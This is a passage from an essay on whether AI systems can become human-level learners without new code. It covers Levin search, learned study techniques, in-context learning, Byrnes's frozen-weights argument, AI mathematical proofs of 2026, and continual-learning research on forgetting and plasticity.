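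Hall replies that humans differ too much from other apes for a difference of degree to explain it. There are about 100,000 chimpanzees, fewer than the number of people born in a day, and their tools hardly improve their chances of survival. People's inventions let them live almost everywhere on Earth. Hall infers that our ancestors crossed "some mental watershed" and acquired a general, unlimited ability to learn. However, a slight improvement in copying and teaching could have made an equally large difference by letting knowledge accumulate, without implying an unlimited ability to learn.

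Some familiar differences between people fit Hall's guess that the average person falls just short of universality, but they don't show that the average person has a limit. Many people stop making progress in mathematics, programming or music, while a few, such as Leibniz and von Neumann, seem to have had no trouble with any field. Hall thought that Newton and Einstein saw things that ordinary people could not have seen however long they took. Evolution need not have made everyone an innovator, since our ancestors could copy the few who were. But someone who gives up on calculus after two years may have reached a limit, or may have needed ten years and a better teacher.

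The scientific community, Hall's main example, could be universal even if most of its members are not. Suppose only one person in a million can get past an obstacle. A single scientist will almost certainly fail, but a population of ten million has more than a 99.99 per cent chance of including someone who can do it. The others only have to understand the result, which is usually easier than discovering it. Teenagers now learn the calculus that Newton and Leibniz had to invent. But if no human brain can get past the obstacle, a larger population won't help. So the variety of human minds makes a community more capable than its members, but it doesn't prove that the community is universal.

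### Time and resources

In Solomonoff's theory, a translator of 1,000 bits adds about 347 to a learner's total squared error. In Levin search, the same translator could make every program up to 1,000 bits longer and the search up to 2^1,000 (about 10^301) times slower. Both learners are universal, but the Levin search might take too long to be of any practical use.

The table shows how long Levin search takes to find a program that runs in one second, depending on how many bits of the program the learner still has to find.

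| Bits still to find | Time |
|---|---|
| 20 | 12 days |
| 30 | 34 years |
| 40 | 35,000 years |
| 50 | 36 million years |

A learner can move up the table by ten bits in three ways. It can run on a computer a thousand times faster (scale), gain experience that makes the program ten bits shorter to describe (learned content), or be given a language in which the program is ten bits shorter from the start (redesign). In this theory the three are interchangeable, so redesign is unnecessary as long as scale and experience can supply enough bits. Hardware alone soon becomes too expensive, because each further bit doubles the amount needed. Experience can supply more bits, because a learner that has worked out how to sort a list can reuse that method in a new program by adding only a few bits.

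These times apply only to blind search, where a wrong answer gives no hint of the right one. Suppose a lock has fifty switches, each either up or down. A burglar may need 2^50 attempts if the lock shows only whether it has opened, but no more than fifty if each switch clicks when it is in the right position. Real learners depend heavily on this kind of partial feedback. A chemist learns something from a reaction that half works, and a neural network adjusts its weights after small errors as well as large ones. How long a subject takes to learn therefore depends on how much feedback it offers and how well the learner uses it, and a proof of universality doesn't establish either.

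*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* uses the example of the Intel 486, a computer chip from 1989. If the chip can't finish some calculation in our lifetimes, that doesn't prove that it isn't a universal computer. Similarly, if an AI has learned nothing new in a field for five years, its owner can't tell from this whether it has reached the limit of what it can learn or is only very slow. If she needs results within ten years, she has reason to consider a redesign in either case.

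## Can a learner acquire better ways of learning without new code?

The owner of an AI that learns slowly could try teaching it how to study before paying for a redesign. People have invented many techniques that make further learning easier, and children acquire them without any change to the brain's design. Some of these techniques bring improvements that we might expect to require a better brain.

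### Techniques that people learn

Written numbers are an old example. A Roman who wanted to multiply CCCXLVII by XXVI would usually have used a counting board, because Roman numerals are hard to calculate with. In place-value notation, where a digit's position shows whether it counts ones, tens or hundreds, the problem is 347 × 26, and a ten-year-old who knows the products of single digits and a procedure for combining them can solve it on paper. Multiplying two n-digit numbers takes n² of these products, but the child only has to think about two digits and a carry at a time. People can keep only a few things in mind at once, and place-value notation makes that limit matter much less, much as a larger working memory would.

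Learning to read gives people access to what others have written, and it also changes how they hear speech. In 1979 José Morais and colleagues asked Portuguese adults to remove the first sound from a made-up word. Those who had never learned to read mostly failed, while people from similar backgrounds who had learned as adults mostly succeeded. In 2010 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues scanned the brains of 63 adults, who had learned to read as children, as adults or not at all. The better they read, the more strongly a region of the left visual cortex responded to written words. Learning to read had changed the connections in people's brains, but presumably not the rules by which brains form connections.

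Other techniques improve the evidence that a learner gets. If a gardener changes a plant's soil, light and water at once and it grows better, the cause could be any one of the changes or any combination of them, which makes seven possibilities. Changing only the soil reduces these to one. In 1999 Zhe Chen and David Klahr taught children between seven and ten to run controlled experiments, changing one thing at a time, and the older ones could still apply the method to new problems seven months later.

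Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, argues in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that even imitation and mind-reading (working out what other people think and want) are techniques that children learn from those around them. In her view, genes give human babies a friendlier temperament than other apes, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and stronger versions of the general learning abilities that many animals have. Babies get the rest from other people. For example, a baby can't see its own face, so it has to learn which facial sensation goes with the sight of a smile. It can learn this from mirrors and from adults who copy its expressions.

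Some evidence for Heyes's view comes from the deaf community in Nicaragua. In a small study published in 2009, Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas tested whether signers understood that someone who hasn't seen an object being moved will look for it in the old place. The older signers, who used few signs for thinking and knowing, did worse than the younger ones. Two years later, the older signers had learned more of these signs and did better. But babies of 15 months have passed some wordless tests of the same ability, though other researchers have had trouble repeating those results.

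If Heyes is right, humans are better than other animals at learning from others partly because they have learned how to do it. In that case, the inherited change that allowed knowledge to accumulate was still necessary but may have been smaller than it seems.

These techniques all depend on the underlying learning algorithm, so Byrnes's reply about courses in how to study, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, applies to them too. A student of economics might expect higher wages to reduce employment, then read that many studies of the minimum wage find no such effect. She has to revise her idea to reconcile the two before she can build on it. She can learn a strategy of looking for contradictions, but her brain still has to revise the idea and store the result.

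Byrnes is right about what does the learning, but that doesn't limit how much a strategy can help. A mathematician without written numbers would find some calculations so slow as to be practically impossible. So learned techniques can replace some improvements to the machinery, if the machinery can acquire and use them.

### Training a network to learn

Researchers can also train a neural network to be good at learning, which is called *meta-learning*. *On Neural Consolidation for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes one way to do this, which is to find starting weights from which the network can learn new tasks efficiently. Ordinary training code then changes those weights for each new task. But a network can also learn a new task while its weights stay fixed. A group at DeepMind and another at Berkeley and OpenAI demonstrated this in 2016. Their experiments worked roughly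 as follows.

1. The network plays two slot machines, each with its own hidden chance of paying out. Before each pull, it receives its previous choice and the result as input.
2. After a hundred pulls or so, the training code adjusts the weights to make the choices that led to winning more likely.
3. The network gets a new pair of machines with new chances of paying out. The weights can't store which machine is better, because the answer changes from pair to pair. To do well, the network must keep track of its results in its *activations*, the temporary values it computes as it runs.
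4. After many thousands of pairs, the researchers freeze the weights and give the network another new pair. It tries both machines for a while, then mostly plays the better one.

Ordinary training, not a programmer, produced the rule for when to stop exploring and stored it in the weights. The rule is therefore learned content, even though it is also a way of learning.

Language models are usually transformers, which use a mechanism called *attention*. For each word, attention compares the network's current activations with those for earlier words and combines information from the most relevant ones. In 2022 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that a simplified form of attention can do the work of a step of gradient descent. Suppose the input contains N examples (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N) of a rule y = wx, and the network has to work out the rule. If w starts at zero, one step of size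 η that reduces half the average squared error gives

w = (η/N)(x₁y₁ + … + x_N y_N).

The prediction for a new x is therefore

wx = (η/N)(y₁ · x₁x + … + y_N · x_N x).

The right-hand side doesn't contain w. It adds up the earlier answers, each multiplied by a measure of how well its x matches the new one, and attention can compute this directly. If the examples are (1, 3) and (2, 6) and η is 0.4, the prediction for x = 4 is 0.2 × (3 × 4 + 6 × 8) = 12, which is correct because the rule is y = 3x. The network makes the prediction it would have made after changing a weight, without changing any. The next layer can take another step, so the number of layers limits how many steps the network can take in one pass.

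A language model can learn in context without being trained on such puzzles. A novel introduces a character and then keeps using the name, and a manual defines a term before relying on it. A model that picks up new information as it reads will predict the rest of these texts better, so training to predict text also rewards in-context learning.

In 2021 Byrnes doubted that anyone would produce a major learning algorithm by automated search. He thought that such a search is best for programs that are very complicated but quick to run, such as image classifiers, which a computer can test thousands of times a second. Learning algorithms work by fairly simple principles that people can understand and write down, and a single test can occupy a supercomputer for weeks. The meta-learning research he knew of only adjusted a few settings in algorithms that people had designed. His argument is a good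 reason to expect people to keep writing the main learning algorithm, but it doesn't show how much a learned procedure running on top of that algorithm could do.

### Can a model with frozen weights learn a new science?

In 2026 Byrnes argued that a model with frozen weights can't reproduce the long-term learning of a system that changes its weights. He imagined a transformer watching another program learn the Atari game Breakout by trial and error. The program starts with random moves and improves over a million steps, while the transformer learns to predict each move. If the transformer's weights were then frozen and it played the game itself, Byrnes expected it to play about as well as the program had by the end, but not to keep improving over another ten million moves and discover strategies the program had never used.

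Solomonoff's ideal predictor could keep improving as the Breakout program would, because its theories include every possible program, among them the Breakout program's learning algorithm. A trained transformer can only do what its fixed layers can compute, so to do the same it would have to reproduce, in its activations alone, the effect of millions of changes to another network's weights. Byrnes thought the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm will know after millions of steps is to run it for millions of steps. He later extended the claim to models trained by reinforcement learning, in which the training code rewards successful results instead of providing examples to copy.

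He accepted that a model might imitate a few steps of learning, as the attention example shows. A frozen model might therefore match what a sealed community of human geniuses could learn in a minute, but he didn't think it could match what they would learn in a hundred years.

In Byrnes's main thought experiment, someone trains a language model on text with no trace of linear algebra, then puts several textbooks on the subject into its input. Linear algebra is the mathematics of matrices, which are tables of numbers that can represent rotations, stretches and other transformations. Byrnes strongly predicted that the model could not answer hard questions that the books don't answer, or develop the subject further. A textbook sentence about matrices usually connects one concept with another, so it makes no sense to a reader who understands neither.

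A person who has never seen linear algebra has the same trouble at first. But a few weeks of study change her brain, and she begins to understand sentences that used to be gibberish, then uses them to understand harder ones. Her notes help because she has changed too. Her earlier self would still need weeks of study to follow them. Byrnes thought that a frozen model is always in the position of that earlier self, and would do no better with the notebooks of Arthur Cayley, who helped develop the theory of matrices.

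Byrnes's technical argument is about *serial depth*, the number of computing steps that can each depend on the result of the one before. In a transformer, the fifth layer can use what the fourth layer computed for the current word and all earlier words, but information never passes from a later layer back to an earlier one. A chain of dependent steps within one pass therefore can't be longer than the number of layers, which was 96 in GPT-3. A longer textbook lets the model do more work in parallel, but it doesn't lengthen the chain. For example, to understand eigenvectors, which are the directions that a matrix leaves unchanged, the model first has to understand how a matrix acts on a direction. He doubted that any model could go from knowing no linear algebra to understanding eigenvectors within one pass.

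One reader objected that reasoning models write out their thoughts. The last layer produces a token (a word or part of a word) that becomes input to the first layer on the next pass, so results from late layers can reach early ones. A model that writes 10,000 tokens has 10,000 passes in which to build a chain of reasoning. If it has a partial understanding of what a matrix is, it can write a clear explanation, which may let its early layers represent the idea quickly.

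Written tokens carry much less information than activations. GPT-3's vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens, so each token held less than 16 bits, while its layers passed along 12,288 numbers per token. A long explanation can make up for some of this difference, but the model has to convert the idea into words and then recover it from them.

Byrnes replied that written reasoning only makes the textbook longer. The textbook presumably already explains that a matrix is a kind of transformation, and if the model can't follow that explanation, it can't follow its own notes either. He conceded that a model could in principle carry out any computation by following written rules, as a clerk can follow instructions without knowing their purpose. But he didn't count this as understanding, and he thought it far too slow to matter.

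The reader answered that reinforcement learning could train a model to write explanations that suit its own early layers. It could learn to notice when it hasn't understood something, try several analogies and return to the one that worked. The process might be messy and very inefficient, but so was the work of the mathematicians who created linear algebra. The reader also doubted that AI systems would need to learn anything so unfamiliar to automate AI research, since they already know the relevant mathematics and computer science from training.

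Serial depth limits what a model can compute in a single pass, but it rules out learning linear algebra in context only if no explanation is clear enough for a model to use within one pass. Byrnes gives reasons to doubt that such an explanation exists, but he doesn't prove that none does. Human experience gives some support to both sides. Place-value notation divides a hard calculation into steps so small that the person doing it never has to grasp the whole, and a model could handle much of linear algebra in the same way. But someone trying to extend a subject also has to decide which steps are worth taking, and that seems to require more than following rules.

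Another reader suggested giving the first layer what the last layer computed for the previous token. This would remove the need to put everything into words, but it would be a redesign. OpenAI may already have done something similar. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, describes GPT-6 Astra as "lightly looped" without explaining the phrase. Engineers generally call a network "looped" if it sends its activations through some of the same layers more than once, which would lengthen the chain.

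Even if Byrnes is right about frozen weights, a learner may not need new code, because the existing training code can change the weights. A developer could let a model study a new subject in context and then train it on what it wrote. Byrnes agreed that repeating this process would be continual learning, but he doubted that language models could acquire useful new concepts this way. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on the same problem, is more optimistic about methods that update the weights after training. If none of these methods worked, language models would need a redesign to learn as people do, but they would also not yet be human-level learners.

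### Tests of learning without weight changes

In 2022 Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind trained transformers on records of other programs learning by trial and error, a method they called *algorithm distillation*. They reported that the transformers had acquired a learning algorithm of their own. Byrnes thought this result and similar ones were misleading. He compared the transformers to someone who watches a friend take twenty attempts to beat the last enemy in a video game and then beats it in two, having learned from the friend how to beat that enemy rather than how to learn.

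To tell the difference, he proposed that the researchers stop the records before the teacher has finished improving, then see whether the student continues to improve beyond anything in them. One reader thought a later experiment had already shown such improvement, but conceded after discussion that he had misread the graph. Another reader trained a small network to imitate a standard method for choosing among slot machines over 50 pulls, and found that it kept learning up to the hundredth pull. The network did go beyond what it was trained to do, but choosing among slot machines requires no new concepts.

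Nobody had run the linear-algebra experiment when Byrnes proposed it. It would be difficult because matrices appear throughout physics, statistics, economics and computer graphics, and a filter would have to remove every trace of them without removing too much else. Researchers could instead train a model only on texts that predate linear algebra. Demis Hassabis has suggested a similar test of whether a model that knew only early-twentieth-century physics could arrive at relativity. But far less text survives from before 1840 than exists today, so if a model trained on the older text failed to understand matrices, the cause might be its limited general training rather than its frozen weights.

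Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes an easier test. Three leading models played the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness, up to 30 times. The researchers gave them the rulebook, a list of the cards and a map, encouraged them to take notes, and told them that only the last fifth of the games would count. An experienced human player achieved 20 of the 21 objectives. The models scored far lower and did no better in their last games than in their first.

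The models made poor use of their practice. Players choose a deck of cards before each game, and the best deck may score twice as much as the worst, but the models kept choosing from a few types. When the researchers gave them an experienced player's advice, they achieved 2 to 3.5 more objectives, and a more detailed guide later had a larger effect. So the models did poorly partly because they couldn't work out good advice for themselves.

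This result was out of date within months. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, also from Epoch AI, reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten games. Better training may have taught them to learn from practice, or their developers may have changed the architecture, so we can't credit the improvement entirely to learned content. The improvement does show that the earlier failure was not a permanent limit of language models. But the game consists of familiar things such as cards, obstacles and fatigue, so a model could master it without learning anything as unfamiliar as linear algebra.

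### New concepts in the AI proofs of 2026

Byrnes also relied on what language models had achieved by then. He thought they were good at using concepts from their training data but bad at inventing new ones, and mathematicians seemed to agree that the models had not produced any useful new ways of thinking. AI has since proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, so we now have much more evidence to judge by.

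Some of these results fit his description. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the model used ideas from a distant part of mathematics. On October 6 OpenAI released more than 370 further results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that it needed none, and that one of the experts whose techniques it used called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

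Byrnes can cite this proof as an example of a model staying within the concepts it learned in training. But the proof also suggests that this limit matters less than it appears to. If experts can be wrong about whether one of the hardest problems in their field needs new concepts, they may be wrong about many other problems too. A model that only combined existing ideas could then make a great many discoveries before it reached the limit.

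The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released on the same day, is harder to reconcile with his view. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is extremely hard to find approximate solutions even slightly better than those the standard methods give. Proofs in this area often depend on a code, a way of writing information with so much repetition that a few random checks can reveal errors. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, says that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". She found it unlike the codes normally used in the field and described its construction as recursive and crazy.

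If she is right, an AI system created a new mathematical object and reasoned about it well enough to prove a theorem that experts had failed to prove for decades. One objection is that the object is still made of familiar parts, such as codes, noise and recursion, but people also make new concepts from old ones. A matrix, for example, is a table of numbers with a rule for multiplying it by another table. A better objection is that one strange code is not a new field, since a field like linear algebra contains dozens of concepts that depend on one another.

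When Moshkovitz read the proof, she found the paper almost impossible to follow and asked Astra, OpenAI's model, what properties the new construction was supposed to have. Astra answered by combining statements from all over the paper. The paper had only just become public, so Astra probably had to learn about the construction from its input. Finding and combining statements is much easier than extending a theory, but Byrnes's thought experiment would lead us to expect Astra to have more trouble even with this.

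Nobody can yet tell whether the largest of the proofs contains new concepts. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's models to prove a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The computer check shows that the proof is correct, but people will have to work through it to find out which ideas made it possible.

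The proofs are weaker evidence about what a model can do with frozen weights than about whether it can form new concepts. OpenAI and Anthropic used internal models, and training on earlier mathematical problems could have added useful new ideas to the weights before the final attempts. Byrnes also stressed that a proof checker gives AI a reliable signal of success, and that human mathematicians managed without one for thousands of years.

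Most research has no such checker. Epoch AI has also tested models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models earned 65 per cent of the marks in October. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that, in a later round, none of six models met the employee standard on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

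Byrnes would predict this reuse of ideas, but a model that could invent new concepts might also reuse old ones if it couldn't tell that its first plan was dull. The models in Epoch's tests did prefer their own work to better work by people. No program can reject a research plan for being unoriginal, whereas a mathematician can check a doubtful proof in Lean and have the model try again if the proof fails.

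## Do today's neural networks keep learning if left unchanged?

The simplest way to keep an AI improving would be to leave its training code running so that its weights keep changing, but two faults of ordinary neural networks hinder this. Training on something new can erase what a network already knew, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. Very long training can also reduce a network's ability to learn, which is called *loss of plasticity*.

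### Why new lessons erase old ones

Suppose a tiny network learns to predict the prices of a café's drinks. It has one weight for coffee and one for milk, both starting at zero, and its prediction is the sum of the weights for a drink's ingredients. At first it is trained only on lattes, which contain both ingredients and cost 4 euros. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's input. The two inputs are equal here, so the weights rise together until each is 2.

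The network then trains only on espressos, which contain no milk and cost 1 euro. It initially predicts 2 euros, so training lowers the coffee weight to 1 and leaves the milk weight unchanged. The network now predicts the right price for espressos but the wrong price for lattes.

| After training on | Coffee weight | Milk weight | Espresso (costs 1) | Latte (costs 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
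| Then espressos | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Then both in turn | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The last row shows that the network could store both prices. It lost the price of a latte because nothing in the second task depended on it. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* explains that training on a new task changes the weights to reduce error on that task, and does nothing to preserve the old one. If the network alternates between training on the two drinks, its error on lattes halves each round.

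Developers use the same remedy, called *replay*, when they mix old examples into new training data. This changes the data and leaves the learning code unchanged. But replay takes time. If an AI learned the same amount of new material every year and also reviewed everything from earlier years, thirty years of learning would take 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 years' worth of training. Reviewing only a sample takes less time, though the sample may miss something.

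Fixing a network's weights completely prevents forgetting, but then the network can't learn anything new. Researchers have called this trade-off the stability–plasticity dilemma since the 1980s. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in Transformer, describes how the brain seems to handle it. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in groups of neurons that overlap very little, while the neocortex changes slowly. People still forget, but gradually. A human-level learner therefore doesn't need a perfect memory, but it does need to be able to learn law without losing its knowledge of chemistry.

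### Networks that stop learning

Replay doesn't help a network that has become bad at learning. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known demonstration of this fault in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They paired off the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to make a long series of tasks. A network might first have to tell cats from houses, then stop signs from school buses. For each task, it was trained on 1,200 pictures and tested on 200 new ones. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, so a falling score would mean the network was getting worse at learning.

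The networks got up to 88 per cent right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear network, which has no intermediate layers, or worse with some settings. An earlier version of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), reports a fall from 89 to 77 per cent.

In a second experiment, a network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to a hundred. At first its earlier training helped it beat networks trained from scratch on the same pictures. After forty kinds it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5 per cent lower than theirs. Forgetting can't explain the decline, because the network kept practising the old kinds.

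A network can fail in this way even when its task and environment stay the same. A simulated four-legged robot was trained to walk on a floor with constant friction. Its performance improved for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after twenty million steps it failed at every attempt.

Many units in the networks had become dormant, hardly ever responding to anything. Others had become nearly identical, and the weights had grown. Large weights may slow learning because a correction of a given size changes them proportionally less. Several popular training techniques, including the Adam optimiser, made the problem worse.

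The researchers' own remedy, *continual backpropagation*, adds a step to ordinary training:

1. For each unit, the code keeps a running average of the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. A low figure means that the rest of the network makes little use of the unit.
2. Every so often, the code picks the least useful unit and gives it new random incoming weights, like those it had before training.
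3. It sets the outgoing weights to zero, so the change doesn't disturb anything the network already does.
4. It leaves the new unit alone for a while, because a unit with no outgoing weights would otherwise be the next to go.

In the experiment with a hundred kinds of object, this replaced about one of the 512 units in the last layer every 200 updates, and the network no longer lost plasticity.

Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent isn't enough and that lasting plasticity requires a continual supply of randomness, but their results support a weaker conclusion. On the ImageNet tasks, a plain penalty on large weights, with no randomness added, also kept the network learning for at least 5,000 tasks. The penalty worked less well with the robot, where it made the weights too small for the robot to keep to a good way of walking. But continual backpropagation also needed a little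 of this penalty there, because without it the results depended heavily on the exact settings.

### Bigger models and stronger weight decay

These networks were small by current standards, and none processed language. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested language models with between 5 million and 314 million parameters. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, starting with English, Chinese and French, with five billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle with fresh text. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, recorded how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy.

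At first, knowing other languages helped with Vietnamese. Later it began to hurt. The smallest model got worse after a single cycle, while one with 83 million parameters held out for seven. The researchers fitted the point at which decline began with

T = 0.000013 × P^0.827,

where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of five-billion-token blocks the model has read. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8.

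The formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with one billion parameters and 9 trillion for one with seven billion. This fits an earlier finding by Springer and colleagues (2025) that billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than two trillion tokens, while seven-billion-parameter models showed no consistent loss at that point. For a trillion parameters, the formula gives about 540 trillion tokens, but this is little more than a guess because such a model would be more than 3,000 times the size of the largest one tested. If the figure is roughly right, the largest models can train for a very long time before this fault matters.

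The decline was also slow, and it appeared even when the model trained on all eight languages mixed together. Its cause is unclear. In one model, more than 95 per cent of the units in one layer went dormant, but in another the share of dormant units stopped rising while learning kept getting worse. The growth of the weights did not match the decline across models either.

The researchers trained every model with the usual amount of *weight decay*, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step:

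new weight = weight after the gradient step − γλ × old weight.

If the step size γ is 0.001 and λ has its usual value of 0.1, weight decay shrinks each weight by one part in 10,000 per step. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to four billion parameters using different values of λ, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. Higher values generally made the models better at learning the new tasks, even in some cases where they had made the original training less successful. The best value was usually 1.0, but it was 0.3 for a model that had trained for much longer. This remedy only changes the value of an existing setting. But each model went through only one round of further training, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the benefit would last for a thousand rounds.

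### Updating a language model after training

The usual way to teach a finished language model is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to reproduce good answers written by someone else. The model tends to forget a lot in the process, partly because it has to imitate text unlike anything it would write itself. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the model learns from its own writing instead. One copy of the model, the "teacher", is given a question and an expert's answer. Another copy, the "student", is given only the question and writes an answer. At each word of that answer, the training code moves the student's probabilities for the next word towards the teacher's.

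The teacher is given the expert's answer but still writes in the model's own style. By one measure, its answers differed from the original model's only about half as much as those of a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning. The student therefore has to change less. In one test, Shenfeld and colleagues taught a model about natural disasters that happened after its training ended. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to direct questions and to indirect ones, such as which countries needed foreign aid.

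| Method | Direct questions | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the articles themselves | 9 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| No training, with the right article in the input | 91 | 100 |

The researchers also taught one model to answer chemistry questions, use software tools and reason about medical cases, one after another. With self-distillation it kept each skill while learning the next, but with ordinary fine-tuning the old skill deteriorated as soon as the new training began. Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times as much computing and still causes some forgetting. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared the two methods on a standard series of eight tasks. Self-distillation averaged 61 and ordinary fine-tuning 55, though on one task self-distillation scored only 28 to fine-tuning's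 59.

A model can also gain new knowledge through an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that developers add while keeping the model's own weights fixed. The most common kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. A large matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns contains 16 million weights, but two thin matrices measuring 4,000 by 8 and 8 by 4,000 contain only 64,000. Developers normally train each adapter, but Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, built a second network that generates one directly from a document. They trained this network on about three million texts until a model with the adapter, but without the document, gave much the same answers as the original model given the document.

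On long documents, the network wrote an adapter in 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, whereas training one on automatically generated questions took one to eight minutes. In a test with short passages, the adapted model achieved 82.5 per cent of the score of a model that could see the passage. On long documents, its share ranged from 86 per cent in one test to about half in two others. The adapter also interfered with the model's other knowledge. When Charakorn and colleagues gave the network an irrelevant text and then asked unrelated questions, the model's score fell by about a quarter in one test and by half in another. They suspect that the network had learned to treat every question as being about the text it had just read, because in training every question was.

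Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizer*, have since made the approach work for a model with 284 billion parameters, twenty times larger than any it had worked for before. In tests on new documents, the model predicted 84.9 per cent of the next tokens correctly with an adapter, compared with 63.4 per cent without one. Others have used generated adapters for code repositories and for skills, and *vSFT* (2026) uses them to update an agent's weights in response to a supervisor's comments. But each document produces its own adapter, so an AI with ten thousand separate adapters could discuss any one document but not two together, and a learner needs to combine what it has read. *Latent Merger* (2026) is an attempt to merge many adapters into one of limited size.

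Self-distillation and Doc-to-LoRA both train a model to behave without a text as it would with the text in its input, so a single round can't give the weights an understanding that the model couldn't reach by reading. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a three-billion-parameter model, which wasn't very good at learning from its input, did worse with self-distillation than with ordinary fine-tuning, while a 14-billion-parameter model did seven points better with self-distillation. Several rounds might go further, though Byrnes doubted that they would give a model useful new concepts.

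### Weights that change at different speeds

Google researchers have tried giving a network something like the brain's two kinds of memory, one that changes quickly and one that changes slowly. In a simplified example, one weight moves half the remaining distance to its target at each step, and another moves 1 per cent of it. After five steps on a new subject, the fast weight has covered 97 per cent of the distance and the slow one 5 per cent. After five more steps on a different subject, only 3 per cent of the fast weight's first change remains, but nearly all of the slow weight's does. A network with both kinds of weight can react quickly without losing old knowledge, provided that lessons worth keeping come up often enough to reach the slow weights.

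*Nested Learning* (2025) extends this to a whole range of speeds and combines it with a network that learns its own update rule. The resulting model, HOPE, did better than standard transformers on several benchmarks. According to the publication *Transformer*, Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought the model probably just forgot a little less. The tests didn't cover new skills in real-world settings, and HOPE had at most 1.3 billion parameters. Ali Behrouz, its lead researcher, also doubted that the design was sufficient.

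### One method for every kind of change?

Most of these methods come with their own tests, which makes the methods hard to compare. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) tested eight of them on the same sequences, made from existing benchmarks, using one eight-billion-parameter model.

When a model had to learn tool use, then finance, then biology, self-distillation was the only method that left it at or above its starting level in all three. A method that rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights gained almost 40 per cent in finance, then lost nearly all of that gain while the model was learning biology.

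The next sequence used facts that changed on Wikipedia from one month to the next, such as who holds an office. Self-distillation had trouble learning the changes, and its score on facts that had *not* changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, handled the changes better without the same damage. But when the model had to predict from companies' annual reports whether their shares would rise, reinforcement learning made it worse, probably because so many of the rewards depended on luck. Self-distillation did well again on this task, and its accuracy on later years rose to about 62 per cent.

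A method that preserves old knowledge helps a learner accumulate skills but hinders it when that knowledge is out of date. People have to both build on old knowledge and replace it, so a human-level learner would need either one method that does both or a way of choosing between several. However, these results come from one small model and an altered form of self-distillation. Shenfeld's teacher was given an expert's answer, whereas the teacher here was the model from the previous stage. It had only the previous month's facts, so it could well have been a poor guide to the new ones.

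### Forecasts and products in 2026

In 2025 Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said the problem might be easier than it seemed. Dwarkesh Patel thought it would not be solved in the next few years, and Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, guessed that solving it would take three to five more big papers.

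At the start of 2026, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, OpenAI and Anthropic still changed their models' weights only between releases. They have since improved the systems around the weights. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory update called Dreaming. *Continual learning in mid-2026* (2026) describes designs of this kind as storing experiences and tidying them up offline while the main model stays mostly fixed. *When Memories Get Good* predicted that such written memories would become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 without a theoretical breakthrough.

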